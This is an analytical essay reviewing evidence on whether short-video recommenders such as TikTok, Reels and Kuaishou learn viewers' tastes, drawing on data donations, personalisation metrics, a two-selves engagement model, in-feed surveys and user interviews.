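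Some users' feeds may also have weaker safeguards than others. Martin cites a Bloomberg report on an internal TikTok review, which described a control group of about 10% of users who did not receive design changes intended to prevent repeated exposure to harmful subjects. If TikTok also assigns automated accounts to such groups, two accounts with the same viewing history could get different amounts of repetition because only one is in a control group.

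## Records donated by real users

Automated accounts can't show how a feed responds to someone with tastes, so some researchers ask real people for their viewing records. Article 15 of the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's main privacy law, lets people request the personal data a company holds about them, and the company has a month to respond. The large platforms also let people in countries such as the United States and Brazil download their data. In a data donation study, people download their file and give it to researchers, usually for a small payment.

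### What a donated record contains

*Studying Behavioral Addiction by Combining Surveys and Digital Traces* (2025) explains that TikTok's viewing history gives only the web address of each video and the time the person started watching it. Researchers have to infer watch time from the gap between the start of one video and the start of the next. If one video starts at 9:00:00 and the next at 9:00:12, the person spent 12 seconds on the first. This doesn't work for the last video before a break, when the gap may last all night. The donated file also lists likes, shares, searches and follows.

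Karnam, Dash and colleagues (2025), in *Setting the Course, but Forgetting to Steer*, compared the files from three platforms.

| Platform | Period the viewing history covers | Short videos included | List of inferred interests |
|---|---|---|---|
| TikTok | About 6 months for some users, 15 for others | Yes | Yes |
| YouTube | The whole life of the account | Yes | No |
| Instagram | One or two weeks | No | Yes |

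Instagram's data file leaves out the Reels a person has watched, so it is useless for this purpose. YouTube's file goes back to the start of the account, so it would suit a study of Shorts well, but the main donation studies of short video have used TikTok.

Karnam and colleagues checked the files by running automated accounts for nearly 30 sessions on each platform in late 2024 and logging everything the accounts did. TikTok's record of views and likes matched the log exactly. But the likes were missing from most of the records Mosnar and colleagues obtained after their audit. Both teams used TikTok in a desktop browser, so the difference is puzzling. Lists of likes have had other gaps too, so TikTok's viewing histories seem more trustworthy than its records of likes.

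The files also lack the two things that would help most: the videos TikTok considered but did not show, and the reason it chose each one it did show. If someone's record contains no jazz, TikTok may have predicted that the person would dislike it, or it may never have considered any. A cookery video could be there because of months of cookery viewing, because of the previous video, or because it was popular everywhere. The viewer may also have found it outside the For You feed, since TikTok has a separate feed for followed creators, and the address and time recorded for a video don't show which feed it came from.

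Donors may also differ from other users. In *Digital Data Donation With Adolescents*, 65.8% of participants donated their TikTok data, and many worried about sharing sensitive information. People whose feeds reveal something private may be the least likely to donate.

### More time and more likes, but no more finished videos

Zannettou, Nemes-Nemeth and colleagues (2024) gathered the main early collection for *Analyzing User Engagement with TikTok's Short Format Video Recommendations using Data Donations*. It covers 9.2 million video views by 347 TikTok users from July 2020 to February 2022. The researchers advertised for Americans, but over half of the donors were in Africa.

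Donors watched 45% of the videos to the end and left 24% before a fifth of the video had played. No donor finished more than 65% of their videos. Zannettou and colleagues then lined up the records by each donor's first recorded day and followed them for 120 days of use.

| Average per person | First day | After 120 days of use |
|---|---|---|
| Time on TikTok | 29 minutes | Over 50 minutes |
| Videos liked, from accounts not followed | 6% | 12% |
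| Videos liked, from followed accounts | 12% | 18% |
| Videos finished, from accounts not followed | 44–46% | No clear change |
| Videos finished, from followed accounts | 38–42% | No clear change |

The rise in time and likes might mean that TikTok was learning what people enjoyed. It could also be habit, if people opened the app more often and liked videos more readily. The choice of donors could also have affected the result, because Zannettou and colleagues accepted only people who still used TikTok and had at least three months of history. Anyone who had quit because the feed disappointed them was missing. The same rise appeared among the 26% of donors with a full 120 days of use, so the averages did not rise only because lighter users' records ended sooner. But these donors, too, were people who had kept using TikTok.

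Like Zannettou and colleagues, we would expect people to finish more videos if the recommendations had improved, but this didn't happen. This is a good reason to doubt that better learning explains the rise, although viewers may have become choosier as the videos improved. TikTok may also have learned donors' main tastes before the records began. Donors already followed 40 accounts on average on their first recorded day, which suggests that many weren't new users.

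A later Washington Post study, *When TikTok Time Adds Up* (Gallagher, 2025), also found that use increased. Light users went from 32 to 71 minutes a day over five months, while heavy users stayed at around four hours. Habit fits this result at least as well as the recommendation system's learning does. TikTok has the most data on heavy users, so their use might also have risen if learning drove the increase, although people who already watch four hours a day have little time to watch more.

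### Counting videos that resemble earlier ones

Vombatkere and colleagues used the same donations to estimate how much of the feed TikTok personalises. They took the first 1,000 recorded videos of each of the 220 donors who had that many, and classified every video as exploitation or exploration. A video counted as exploitation, meaning that TikTok had personalised it, if it met any of these conditions:

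- It had the same creator as one of the previous 50 videos.
- It shared a hashtag with one of the previous 50 that the person had liked.
- It shared a hashtag with one of the previous 50 that the person had watched to the end.
- It shared a hashtag with any earlier video that the person had saved as a favourite.
- It shared a hashtag with any earlier video from a creator the person followed.

(The paper lists two more conditions, but any video that meets them also meets the first.) The researchers ignored generic hashtags such as "fyp" and grouped related ones, so that "bieber" would match "belieber".

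By this rule, just over half of the videos in real users' feeds were personalised. When the researchers shuffled the feeds, replacing each video with one from the same position in another person's feed, about 20% still matched by chance. They also ran five automated accounts that watched, skipped, liked and followed with fixed probabilities, and 31% of the videos in those accounts' feeds matched.

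Vombatkere and colleagues conclude that TikTok personalises 30% to 50% of the videos. The upper figure takes the rate for real users at face value, and the lower one subtracts the 20% that matched in shuffled feeds. We can narrow this down with two assumptions: that every personalised video meets the rule, and that 20% of the others meet it by chance. If p is the personalised share and half of all videos match, then

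p + 0.2(1 − p) = 0.5

which gives p = 0.375. So the arithmetic behind the range is reasonable, provided the rule detects personalisation.

The comparison with automated accounts is weaker because most of the conditions depend on what the viewer did. Someone who finishes and likes more videos has more chances of a match, even in an identical feed. One of the five automated accounts skipped everything, so none of its videos could match through a liked or finished one. Part of the gap between 31% and just over half may come from the viewers' behaviour rather than from TikTok's choices.

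The same problem affects another of the paper's conclusions, that liking and following are the main drivers of personalisation. The quarter of users with the most matches had liked 14% of their videos, compared with 3% for the quarter with the fewest, and 30% of their videos came from creators they followed, compared with 2%. But the rule produces more matches for people who like and follow more, so these differences could appear even if TikTok ignored both actions. Some users in the top quarter may also have spent more time in the separate feed for followed creators. The controlled audits of likes and follows are better evidence, although their results conflict.

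### Why a good recommendation can count as exploration

A more basic objection is that the rule detects whether a video resembles earlier ones, not whether it suits the viewer's tastes. Suppose a system recommends a jazz video to a tennis fan, as in YouTube's example, and the person loves it. The rule would call this exploration because the video shares no creator or hashtag with the tennis videos, even though it was an excellent personal recommendation.

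If a feed followed every finished video with another that has the same hashtag, the rule would classify nearly all of its videos as personalised, even though the feed was simply matching the last video. A feed that kept finding new subjects the viewer loved might score little more than the 20% expected by chance. A feed can therefore score higher despite having learned less about the viewer's tastes.

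Apart from favourites and followed creators, the rule also uses only the previous 50 videos, or about half a day's viewing for the median donor. If someone watches chess videos every Sunday and TikTok offers one the following Sunday, the rule will usually classify it as exploration, even though TikTok has retained the interest for a week.

The study is good evidence that TikTok's recommendations resemble videos a person recently watched far more often than chance would produce. It measures similarity between videos in the feed, so it cannot show whether TikTok has learned tastes that extend to new subjects. Vombatkere and colleagues acknowledge that they have no record of which videos TikTok personalised, and that their method may sometimes give only a lower bound. They still suggest that TikTok deliberately recommends many videos outside users' known interests. The half of the feed that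 didn't match is weak evidence for that, since it could include recommendations like the jazz video.

The rate also rose over the first 100 videos and then stayed roughly constant. This doesn't necessarily mean that TikTok learns quickly and then stops improving. The early rise is partly due to the method, because the first few videos have hardly any earlier ones to match. And if many of the records began when the accounts were already months old, they would have missed most of the learning.

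### How specific the matches are

Vombatkere and colleagues tested inserting videos into other people's feeds and gave each video a personalisation score of 1 minus the fraction of those feeds in which the rule gave it the same label.

Videos labelled exploitation had an average score of 0.83, so they would have matched only about 17% of the other feeds. A rule that mostly detected popular hashtags would have found matches in nearly everyone's feed, so the recommendations were clearly related to each person's own viewing.

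Videos labelled exploration scored only 0.08 on average, which the researchers take as a sign that TikTok probably hadn't personalised them. The low average doesn't support that conclusion. Most videos don't match most people's feeds, so a video that doesn't match one person's recent viewing usually won't match anyone else's. The jazz video would also score low, even if TikTok had chosen it specifically for that tennis fan.

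The high score for matching videos does not show which kind of model a feed uses either. A feed that matched only the last video watched would also make recommendations specific to each person, because people have usually just watched different things.

### Months of viewing, compared by content

*Counting How the Seconds Count* (Masood, Kannan and colleagues, 2025), the most thorough of the newer studies, compares the videos themselves instead of their hashtags. Hashtags can mislead. For example, two videos were both tagged "reddye", but one was about dyeing hair and the other about food colouring. The researchers collected 100 TikTok users' viewing histories, most covering about six months or more, and analysed 2.65 million videos.

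The researchers used an AI model that processes both picture and sound to produce an embedding for each video, then sorted the embeddings into 100 groups, such as pets or make-up tutorials. To check the groups, they showed 22 people two pairs of videos at a time and asked which pair was more alike. People picked the pair from the same group 85% of the time, compared with the 50% expected from guessing.

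On an average day, TikTok showed each person videos from about 52 of the 100 groups, but the person's five most-watched groups took up about half of their viewing time. About four of those five changed from one day to the next. Over 160 days, the median user's top five groups took up only 21% of viewing time. Masood and colleagues conclude that people's feeds are narrow on any one day but varied over several months.

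Some of this change may be random. People saw about 330 videos a day, or roughly six per group, so one long video could put a group into the day's top five. The ranking also uses viewing time, so it reflects what people chose to watch as well as what TikTok offered.

The records also show signs of continuity. The top fives from two days had about one group in common on average, compared with the 0.25 expected if each had been picked at random from the 100 groups. This could mean that people's interests last, or only that a few groups are popular with everyone. Comparing one person's top five with another person's on the next day would help separate these explanations. *A Large-scale Dataset with Behavior, Attributes, and Content of Mobile Short-video Platform* (2025) describes a dataset that covers 10,000 volunteers and includes the videos' content, which might allow a similar test on a larger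 scale.

Masood and colleagues also found that the videos TikTok recommended had fewer and fewer likes as time went on, and interpreted this as TikTok moving from widely popular videos to ones that suit the individual. But they collected the like counts afterwards, so the videos people saw first had more time to gain likes, and the decline might have appeared even if TikTok had learned nothing.

In another test, they trained a model to predict whether someone would watch more than 10% of a video. Using the video's content and the time of viewing, it was right 69.65% of the time. Adding the viewer's identity and how much they had already watched in that session barely changed accuracy, at 69.61%, but raised AUC from 0.771 to 0.795. The test may understate the effect of personal taste, because TikTok had already chosen the videos for each person and had probably removed many of those whose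 appeal would have varied most between viewers.

### What happens after a watch, a skip or a like

Donated records can also show how a feed changes after a particular action. The Philadelphia Inquirer's *TikTok’s mental health ‘rabbit hole’?* (2025) carries a Washington Post analysis of 14.8 million videos shown to nearly 900 American users. The Post used keywords in speech and on-screen text to sort the videos by topic. For each video, it counted how many of the 50 videos shown before it and the 50 shown after it were on the same topic, and compared the two counts. It did this separately for videos the person skipped and videos they watched at least 90% of the way through.

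It took an average of 1.3 skips to undo the effect of watching one video about cats or politics, and 2.2 for one about mental health. TikTok called the method incomplete and said it doesn't "reflect the reality of how our recommendation system works".

If these figures are right, the feed changes after skips as well as after watching, and the change depends on the topic. But the viewer's actions may not have caused these changes. People may watch a topic when it is new to them and skip it when they have had enough, often at the end of a run of similar videos. The topic would then become less common after the skip even if TikTok had ignored the skip. Laura Edelson, a computer scientist who collaborated with the Post, suggests that mental health may be a subject people want only sometimes. If so, TikTok might be right to keep offering it after a few skips.

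The Post also found that watching videos about romantic relationships made people more likely to see ones about mental health. Vombatkere and colleagues' rule could easily miss this kind of connection between topics. TikTok might have inferred something about the viewer, but the two topics may also just share an audience.

Masood and colleagues made a similar comparison for 83,187 likes, measuring how far the liked video's embedding was from those of the videos before and after it. For scale, two gaming videos were 28 apart, while a gaming video and a concert video were about 57 apart. The videos shown after a like were further from the liked video than those shown before it, by an average of 4.60 for the 10 videos on each side, 0.78 for the 50 on each side and 0.35 for the 100 on each side. If TikTok responded to a like by showing more of the same, the later videos should have been closer.

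Multiplying each gap by the number of videos gives totals of 46, 39 and 35, so the whole difference comes from the nearest ten videos. Beyond those ten, the videos before and after were about equally similar to the liked one. The most likely explanation is that people often like a video during a short run of similar ones, and then the run ends. Shares followed the same pattern.

Masood and colleagues conclude that TikTok's recommendations do not reflect what a person has just done. A profile built from thousands of videos would produce this result, since one like would barely change it. The result is evidence against a feed that responds to every like, but not against every form of last-video matching. In the researchers' browser sessions, TikTok loaded 5 to 11 videos at a time. If it matched each batch only to the last video of the one before, most likes would have no effect either.

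The embeddings may also miss changes of subject. One of the 100 groups consists of people talking into microphones, on any subject. If liking a video about anxiety led to more videos about anxiety in different styles, the distances might hardly change, but the Post's keywords could detect the increase.

Neither analysis can show what would have happened if the same person had skipped the video. Kaplan and colleagues could make that comparison with cloned accounts.

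## What viewers say when asked

Researchers who use viewing logs, audits or donated records treat watching as a sign of interest. But people sometimes keep watching videos they would rather have skipped, and a longer viewing record doesn't show which ones. So some companies and researchers have asked viewers directly, through questions in the feed, ratings of whole sessions and interviews.

### How more watching can be worth less

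*The Challenge of Understanding What Users Want* (Kleinberg, Mullainathan and Raghavan, 2022) compares a platform to a party host deciding whether to refill a bowl of crisps that a guest has nearly emptied. The guest may love crisps, or may be hoping that the host will put the bowl somewhere else. A host who judges only by how much the guest eats can't tell which, and may make matters worse by refilling the bowl out of kindness.

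In Kleinberg and colleagues' mathematical model, each viewer has two selves. An impulsive self reacts to the current video, and if the video appeals to it, the viewer goes straight on to the next one. Otherwise a forward-looking self decides whether to stay. The forward-looking self also decides whether to open the app at all, and the researchers treat its preferences as what the viewer actually wants.

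The model describes a session with four numbers:

- **v** is the average value of a video to the forward-looking self while it still wants to watch.
- **W** is the value of spending the same time on something else.
- **q** is the chance, after each video, that the forward-looking self still wants more.
- **p** is the chance that a video appeals to the impulsive self. Kleinberg and colleagues call this "moreishness".

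At first the forward-looking self benefits from watching. This phase lasts 1/(1 − q) videos on average, and each video is worth v − W more than the alternative. Once that self has had enough, the impulsive self continues for another p/(1 − p) videos on average, and each of these costs the viewer W. Adding the two phases gives

average videos watched = 1/(1 − q) + p/(1 − p)

average value to the viewer = (v − W)/(1 − q) − pW/(1 − p)

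Suppose that v is 2 and W is 1. The table shows what happens when the platform changes the kind of videos it recommends.

| Videos recommended | q | p | Videos watched | Value to the viewer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original mix | 0.8 | 0 | 5 | 5 |
| Videos that hold the viewer's real interest longer | 0.875 | 0 | 8 | 8 |
| More moreish videos | 0.8 | 0.75 | 8 | 2 |
| Still more moreish videos | 0.8 | 0.833 | 10 | 0 |

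The platform records the same average session of eight videos in the second and third rows, although the viewer gets four times as much value from one as from the other. If p rises above its level in the last row, the value becomes negative and the viewer stops opening the app. Engagement would therefore rise steadily and then fall to zero, which is how Kleinberg and colleagues explain heavy users who suddenly quit.

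Moreish videos, which make people want to watch another, can still benefit the viewer. If the average value of a video rises from 2 to 2.4 as p goes from 0 to 0.5, the viewer watches six videos instead of five and gets a value of 6 instead of 5. But the platform can observe only the session's length, not its value to the viewer.

A longer viewing history would not solve this problem, because a profile built from 100,000 videos could have it just as easily as a system that matches only the last one. The problem doesn't require a greedy platform either, since the platform in the model is trying to make its viewers happy.

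The model shows that what people watch can differ from what they value, but not how often this happens. The platform in the model records only the length of each session, whereas a real platform also records which videos a person skipped, finished or liked. Kleinberg and colleagues suggest that even a small amount of additional data could help a platform tell whether people value what they watch. Survey answers and return visits are two sources of such data. Return visits are useful because, in the model, the forward-looking self decides whether to come back.

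### Questions inside the Facebook Reels feed

In January 2026 Meta gave details of a survey that asks Facebook Reels viewers how well videos match their interests. Meta surveys viewers in randomly chosen sessions, collects thousands of answers a day, and weights them because people who answer may differ from people who don't.

Meta first used the answers to check its existing rules of thumb for identifying people's interests. The rules had a precision of 48.3%, meaning that when they picked out a video as a match, the viewer agreed slightly less than half the time. Recall is the percentage of matches, as judged by viewers, that the rules picked out, and accuracy is the percentage of all predictions, positive or negative, that were correct.

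| Measure | Old rules | Survey-trained model |
|---|---|---|
| Precision | 48.3% | 63.2% |
| Recall | 45.4% | 66.1% |
| Accuracy | 59.5% | 71.5% |

Social Media Today reported that the alignment of Meta's recommendations with people's true interests had risen from 48.3% to more than 70%, but this appears to compare the old precision with the new accuracy. Precision itself rose from 48.3% to 63.2%. Neither measure is the percentage of the feed that matches people's interests.

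That percentage can be worked out for the test data, however. If b is the share of videos that viewers called a match, a model's mistakes are the matches it missed, b × (1 − recall), plus the videos it wrongly picked out, b × recall × (1/precision − 1). These add up to 1 − accuracy. Solving for b gives 0.392 with the old figures and 0.394 with the new ones, which implies that viewers called about 39% of the videos a match. For every 1,000 videos, the results would be roughly as follows.

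| Prediction and answer | Old rules | Survey-trained model |
|---|---|---|
| Predicted a match, viewer agreed | 178 | 260 |
| Predicted a match, viewer disagreed | 191 | 151 |
| Predicted no match, viewer called it a match | 215 | 133 |
| Predicted no match, viewer agreed | 416 | 456 |

The old rules look worse when compared with simple guessing than their precision suggests. Picking videos at random would have given a precision of 39%, and predicting "no match" every time would have been right 61% of the time, slightly more often than the rules were. The new model clearly beats both kinds of guessing, but it still misses a third of the matches, and more than a third of the videos it picks are not matches.

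The 39% is only a rough guide to how well Reels suits its viewers. Meta reduced the five-point answers to two classes, and a rating of 3 could fall in either one. A stricter cutoff would produce fewer matches from the same answers.

The new model takes the main ranking model's existing predictions as inputs, along with information about the video and the viewer's behaviour. Its success suggests that the platform's records already contained a good deal of information about people's stated interests. The system needed the survey answers to learn how to interpret those records.

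Meta also found that a good match depends on a video's sound, production style and mood, and on the viewer's motivation, as well as on the topic. Audits that count topics wouldn't measure these other factors. For someone who likes cooking, a feed could raise its share of cooking videos from 10% to 40% and still show ones they dislike.

### What changed in the live feed

Meta tested the survey-trained model on more than 10 million users. High survey ratings rose by 5.4%, low ratings fell by 6.84%, and total engagement rose by 5.2%. If the 5.4% is a relative increase, a feed with 39 highly rated videos in every 100 would then have about 41, an improvement few people would notice.

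Engagement and stated interest rose together in this test. Under the two-selves model, the change seems more likely to have held viewers' real interest for longer than to have added moreish videos. The test doesn't prove this, because a video can match someone's interests and still keep them watching longer than they would like.

Meta is reporting on its own product, and outsiders cannot repeat the test. It also judged the model partly by the same kind of survey answers it had trained the model to predict. That is a fair test of whether the model can predict stated interest, but predicting stated interest is only one of the three things that learning a taste can mean.

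In the post, Meta says it uses the new model to "re-rank the user interest profile" and find more candidate videos that match that profile. This is better evidence that Reels models a viewer's preferences than the recent likes and views listed in Meta's system card, because it refers to a profile that the system uses to choose videos.

The survey-trained model probably has limited influence on the final ranking. Meta says videos with a high predicted match get a "modest boost", while those with a low one move down. The ten significant predictions in Meta's June 2026 system card are all about behaviour, such as watching, liking or hiding a reel, rather than survey answers. The card doesn't list every prediction, but it suggests that Reels still relies mainly on predicting what people will do.

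### Asking about satisfaction on Kuaishou

In *Towards End-to-End Alignment of User Satisfaction via Questionnaire in Video Recommendation*, Li, He and colleagues (2026) describe a different question, which the Chinese app Kuaishou asks some viewers. "Are you satisfied with this video?" appears at the bottom of the screen, and viewers can choose satisfied, dissatisfied or uncertain. They distinguish this from asking about interests, which they regard as relatively long-term, whereas satisfaction concerns the experience of one video.

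The question appears on about 0.5% of video views, and fewer than 2% of those who see it respond, which gives at most one answer for every 10,000 views. A user who watches 134 videos a day, the average in Kuaishou's 2023 test, would answer about once every 75 days. That is too few answers for any system to build a personal profile, so it has to use everyone's answers to learn how behaviour relates to satisfaction, then apply that to each person's behaviour.

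Kuaishou's engineers found that people engaged less than usual with videos they called unsatisfying and more than usual with those they called satisfying. This is evidence that behaviour gives some indication of what people think of a video. But Kuaishou asks the question only after someone has watched for seven seconds or reached the halfway point, so the comparison leaves out most quick skips. It also covers only reactions to individual videos, whereas the problem in the two-selves model comes from watching for too long, which someone could regret even if every video satisfied them.

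### Which answers predict a return visit

Bakhshi and colleagues at Meta tested whether survey answers could predict if someone would return the next day. Between December 2024 and January 2025, they asked separate groups of people in 18 countries whether a video matched their interests, whether it was worth their time, or how likely they were to come back for similar posts. They call the last measure Retentive Relevance.

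The questions appeared at random after videos, including ones people had skipped. That avoids the gap in Kuaishou's survey. Viewers gave 58,872 answers about interests, 76,263 about time and 63,708 about returning.

The researchers started with a model that predicted next-day visits from a person's activity that day and over the previous 28 days, the video, and some demographic information. They counted a visit only if the person watched more than a minimal number of recommended videos. They then added the answers to the model, one question at a time.

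| Information used | Correct predictions, all users | Correct predictions, users with little history |
|---|---|---|
| Behaviour and background only | 78.0% | 73.0% |
| Plus interest match | 78.2% | 73.1% |
| Plus worth the time | 78.0% | 73.2% |
| Plus likelihood of returning | 83.0% | 76.0% |

Only the answers about returning made a statistically significant difference. For users with little history, they also raised AUC from 0.63 to 0.70. A single answer therefore helps predict whether someone comes back, even when the company already has a month of data on their behaviour.

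The answer may reflect attachment to the app more than a taste for the kind of video just watched. Someone who opens the app every morning may say "very likely" after almost any video because they expect to be back. Asking the same person about several videos would help separate the two. The question would be measuring taste if the answers varied from video to video and predicted which kinds the person later watched, and attachment if the answers were nearly all the same.

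One video is a tiny part of a day's viewing, so we shouldn't expect its match with a viewer's interests to predict much about whether they return the next day. The result for interest match therefore doesn't show that matching interests is useless for retention. Meta reported better retention when it used predicted interest to change many recommendations, which tests more directly whether matching interests matters.

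Bakhshi and colleagues also trained a model to predict the answers about returning. For 14 days, they used it to adjust a live feed, moving videos with high predicted scores up and those with low scores down. Sessions per user rose by 0.03%, with a margin of error nearly as large, and use of the "Not interested" button fell by 2.6%. People skipped slightly less and liked slightly more. The gains are small, and the researchers acknowledge that neither a next-day prediction nor a two-week test can establish long-term value to the user.

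Returning to an app is arguably closer to a considered choice than continuing to scroll. In the two-selves model, the forward-looking self alone decides whether to return. Real people also open apps out of habit or boredom, so return visits are far from conclusive evidence of what people want, though they are probably better evidence than session length.

### Do people prefer videos unlike their history?

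When Masood and colleagues asked TikTok users to rate their feeds, the feeds with higher ratings tended to be less like what those users had watched before. A feed that had learned someone's tastes well might be expected to be more like it.

The study had 68 participants, 13 on a university campus and 55 recruited online. Each person browsed their own For You feed in two ten-minute sessions. One session was normal, and in the other a browser extension secretly removed some videos. The researchers used only the normal session to compare the feed with people's histories. Participants rated that session's content from 1 to 7.

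Masood and colleagues sorted the videos into their 100 content groups and measured how far the mix in each session differed from the mix in that person's donated history. Sessions that differed more tended to get higher ratings. The slope was 0.033, with p = 0.02, so a relationship at least this strong would appear about 2% of the time if there were none. They call the association small, but conclude that people like change and that people's interests never settle.

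That conclusion goes too far, partly because the distance depends on how many videos a session contains. A history of tens of thousands of videos can include all 100 groups, while a session of 28 videos can include at most 28, so a session with fewer videos is less able to resemble the full history. People who enjoy their videos probably watch each one for longer and so get through fewer in ten minutes. Their sessions would then get higher ratings and look less like their histories, even if novelty had no effect.

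A session can also differ from someone's history without containing anything new. Suppose half of a person's history is about pets and half is about cookery. A session of only pet videos would differ greatly from that history, even though the person has watched hundreds of pet videos. If they rated the session highly, they might have been in the mood for pets.

The study has other limits. About 91% of the participants were between 18 and 34, and everyone used TikTok in a browser on a Mac, which some weren't used to. The comparison required both a rating and a donated history, and donating was optional, so it may include fewer than 68 people. Nobody assigned participants to familiar or unfamiliar sessions, so the study can't show that unfamiliarity caused the higher ratings.

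Even if the result holds up, it would not be evidence against TikTok having learned people's tastes, because TikTok also chose the sessions that were unlike their viewing history. If TikTok could predict which new subjects people would enjoy, it would produce unfamiliar sessions that they rated highly. Only ratings of individual videos on unfamiliar topics could test whether it can do this.

### What people take as proof of being known

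For *The Algorithmic Crystal* (2022), Lee, Mieczkowski and colleagues interviewed 24 students from two community colleges and a private university in California between February and May 2021. Their average age was 23, and 18 were women. Most believed that TikTok learned who they were and what they liked from their behaviour.

Many participants were most impressed when the feed reflected several sides of them at once. One listed education, pets, theatre, horses and a particular style of humour among her interests, and liked how they all blended into one page. She called its accuracy "pretty insane". Another said TikTok was showing her "everything from the corners of my mind". A feed that focused on one interest, even accurately, could seem to reduce a person to that interest.

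People also expected the feed to adapt as they changed. They described some parts of themselves as fairly stable, such as their nationality, native language or a lifelong passion for theatre, and others as likely to change, such as an interest in baking or a television programme. They judged the system by how well it adjusted to all of these parts.

These impressions are reasonable evidence against a feed that matches only the last video, because such a feed would tend to stay on one subject until the viewer finished something else. But the impressions can't show whether the system uses a stored profile of the viewer or a sum of similarities to many past videos.

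Variety can also make a feed seem better matched to a viewer's tastes than it is. In Masood and colleagues' records, people saw videos from about 52 of the 100 content groups on an average day. Someone with five interests would probably find several of them in a feed this varied, particularly if they included popular subjects such as pets and comedy. A researcher could test whether the mix was personal by showing people their own feed and somebody else's and asking which was theirs.

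The interviews may also have encouraged people to think of TikTok as something that knows them. In one question, Lee and colleagues asked participants how they would describe the algorithm if it were a person. That is a good way to explore how people imagine the system, which was the purpose of the study, but the answers are weak evidence of how it works.

Strecker's *Becoming Intimate with Algorithms*, a more recent study from Brazil, used interviews with 20 TikTok users to explore the idea that algorithms know "us better than we know ourselves". This is hard to test by asking people, because they can't confirm something about themselves that they don't know.

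### When the feed gets people wrong

Ellen Simpson and Bryan Semaan interviewed 16 LGBTQ+ people about TikTok. Lee and colleagues summarise the study as showing that recommendations can both affirm and violate a person's sense of identity, so the same feed can seem accurate to someone at one moment and wrong at another. They also cite research finding that some users believe TikTok recognises, classifies and suppresses social identities.

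Someone who dislikes football swipes past a football video and forgets it. But if a feed repeatedly gets a viewer's identity wrong, such as by showing them videos for people of another gender or with a condition they don't have, they may wonder what the system has inferred about them. Real Life's *mirror of your mind*, an essay about TikTok, describes people asking online why "TikTok thinks I'm" bisexual, a man, an alcoholic or a parent of two.

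According to the essay, such recommendations can make people question who they are, as if the app must have noticed something they had missed. This makes the feed's reputation for insight hard to disprove, because even a recommendation that doesn't fit can look like a deeper insight than one that does. Yet a video about ADHD may appear in someone's feed because it is popular, or because the system is exploring. If the person then watches it to work out why it is there, the system counts that as interest and may show them more videos like it.

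People also complain that they can't correct the feed. Kaplan and colleagues cite interview studies in which users said TikTok kept recommending upsetting videos after they had pressed "Not Interested". In their audit, pressing the button usually reduced a topic more than skipping did, though the topic often returned once the account started watching it again. They point out that a change large enough for an audit to detect may still fall short of what users expect. Someone who asks never to see a topic again will count a single reappearance as a failure, even if the system has cut the topic's share of the feed from 40% to 5%.

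These interviews are useful for learning what kinds of success and failure viewers notice, but not how common either is. The samples are small, and people who have had a striking experience with a feed may be more willing to talk about it. People also remember a strange coincidence much more easily than the two hundred ordinary videos around it.

### Does the swipe make an ordinary system feel accurate?

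In his essay for the Knight First Amendment Institute, Narayanan attributes TikTok's apparent accuracy to the app's design, mainly to how easily viewers can swipe past a bad recommendation.

An invented example shows how large this effect could be. Suppose a feed recommends 30 videos, and the viewer enjoys half of them for 30 seconds each and takes two seconds to swipe away each of the others. The misses take up 30 seconds of an eight-minute session, or about 6%. If the same viewer got the same 30 videos on a site where going back and choosing again took 20 seconds per miss, the misses would take up five minutes out of twelve and a half, or 40%. The recommendations are equally accurate, but the first session would probably feel much better.

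The available figures are consistent with frequent misses. In Masood and colleagues' collection, people watched half of the videos for less than a tenth of their length. On Facebook Reels, the survey results imply that viewers called only about 39% of the rated videos a match. That is far below the "insane" accuracy that interviewees described, although they were talking about a different app.

Viewers who answer a survey inside the feed rate one video right after it appears, so poor recommendations count as much as good ones. Viewers in an interview have to sum up thousands of videos from memory, and will hardly remember the ones they swiped away. If Narayanan is right, people's general impressions of a feed should be more favorable than their ratings of its individual videos. Asking TikTok users for both would be a simple way to test this.

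But the swipe can't explain everything. In Meta's live test, both groups used the same app with the same swipe, and the group with the survey-trained model gave better ratings, so the choice of videos must have caused the difference. This means people respond to better matching, although the gain was modest.

Another experiment by Masood and colleagues complicates both explanations. When their browser extension removed 30% of the videos at random, the average engagement rating fell from 5.26 to 4.79 out of 7 among 34 online participants, who didn't know that anything was missing. Removing 5% made no significant difference in a group of 21. The layout was the same in both sessions, and random removal should have left the remaining videos just as well matched to the viewer. Masood and colleagues suspect that TikTok arranges videos in a deliberate order, for example by keeping similar ones apart,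 and that removing many videos disrupts that order. If so, how much viewers enjoy a session depends partly on the order of the videos, and they could easily mistake the effect of good ordering for a sign that the system understands their tastes.

Narayanan's comparison of TikTok with its rivals also limits how much the swipe can explain. YouTube Shorts and Instagram Reels copied the swipe, but he judged that they didn't work as well. He attributed this to other differences, such as Shorts videos that creators had cropped from widescreen and Instagram's focus on the accounts people follow. His argument is therefore about the whole product, including the supply of videos, which makes it harder to test than a claim about the swipe alone.

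Researchers could test this directly by giving two groups the same personalised list of videos, one in a full-screen feed and the other as thumbnails to click. Both groups would rate each video and then say how well the app seemed to know them. If their ratings were similar but the full-screen group felt better understood, the layout would explain the difference. To find out how much the recommendations contribute, the researchers could keep the full-screen feed and give some people a list chosen for somebody else.

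Narayanan may well be right that TikTok's algorithm is standard, but that wouldn't mean it has learned little about its viewers. Kuaishou and Douyin have published designs that search tens of thousands of a viewer's past videos. If such methods are now standard, a standard system can learn a great deal about what someone watches, though swiping can still make it seem to have learned more than it has.
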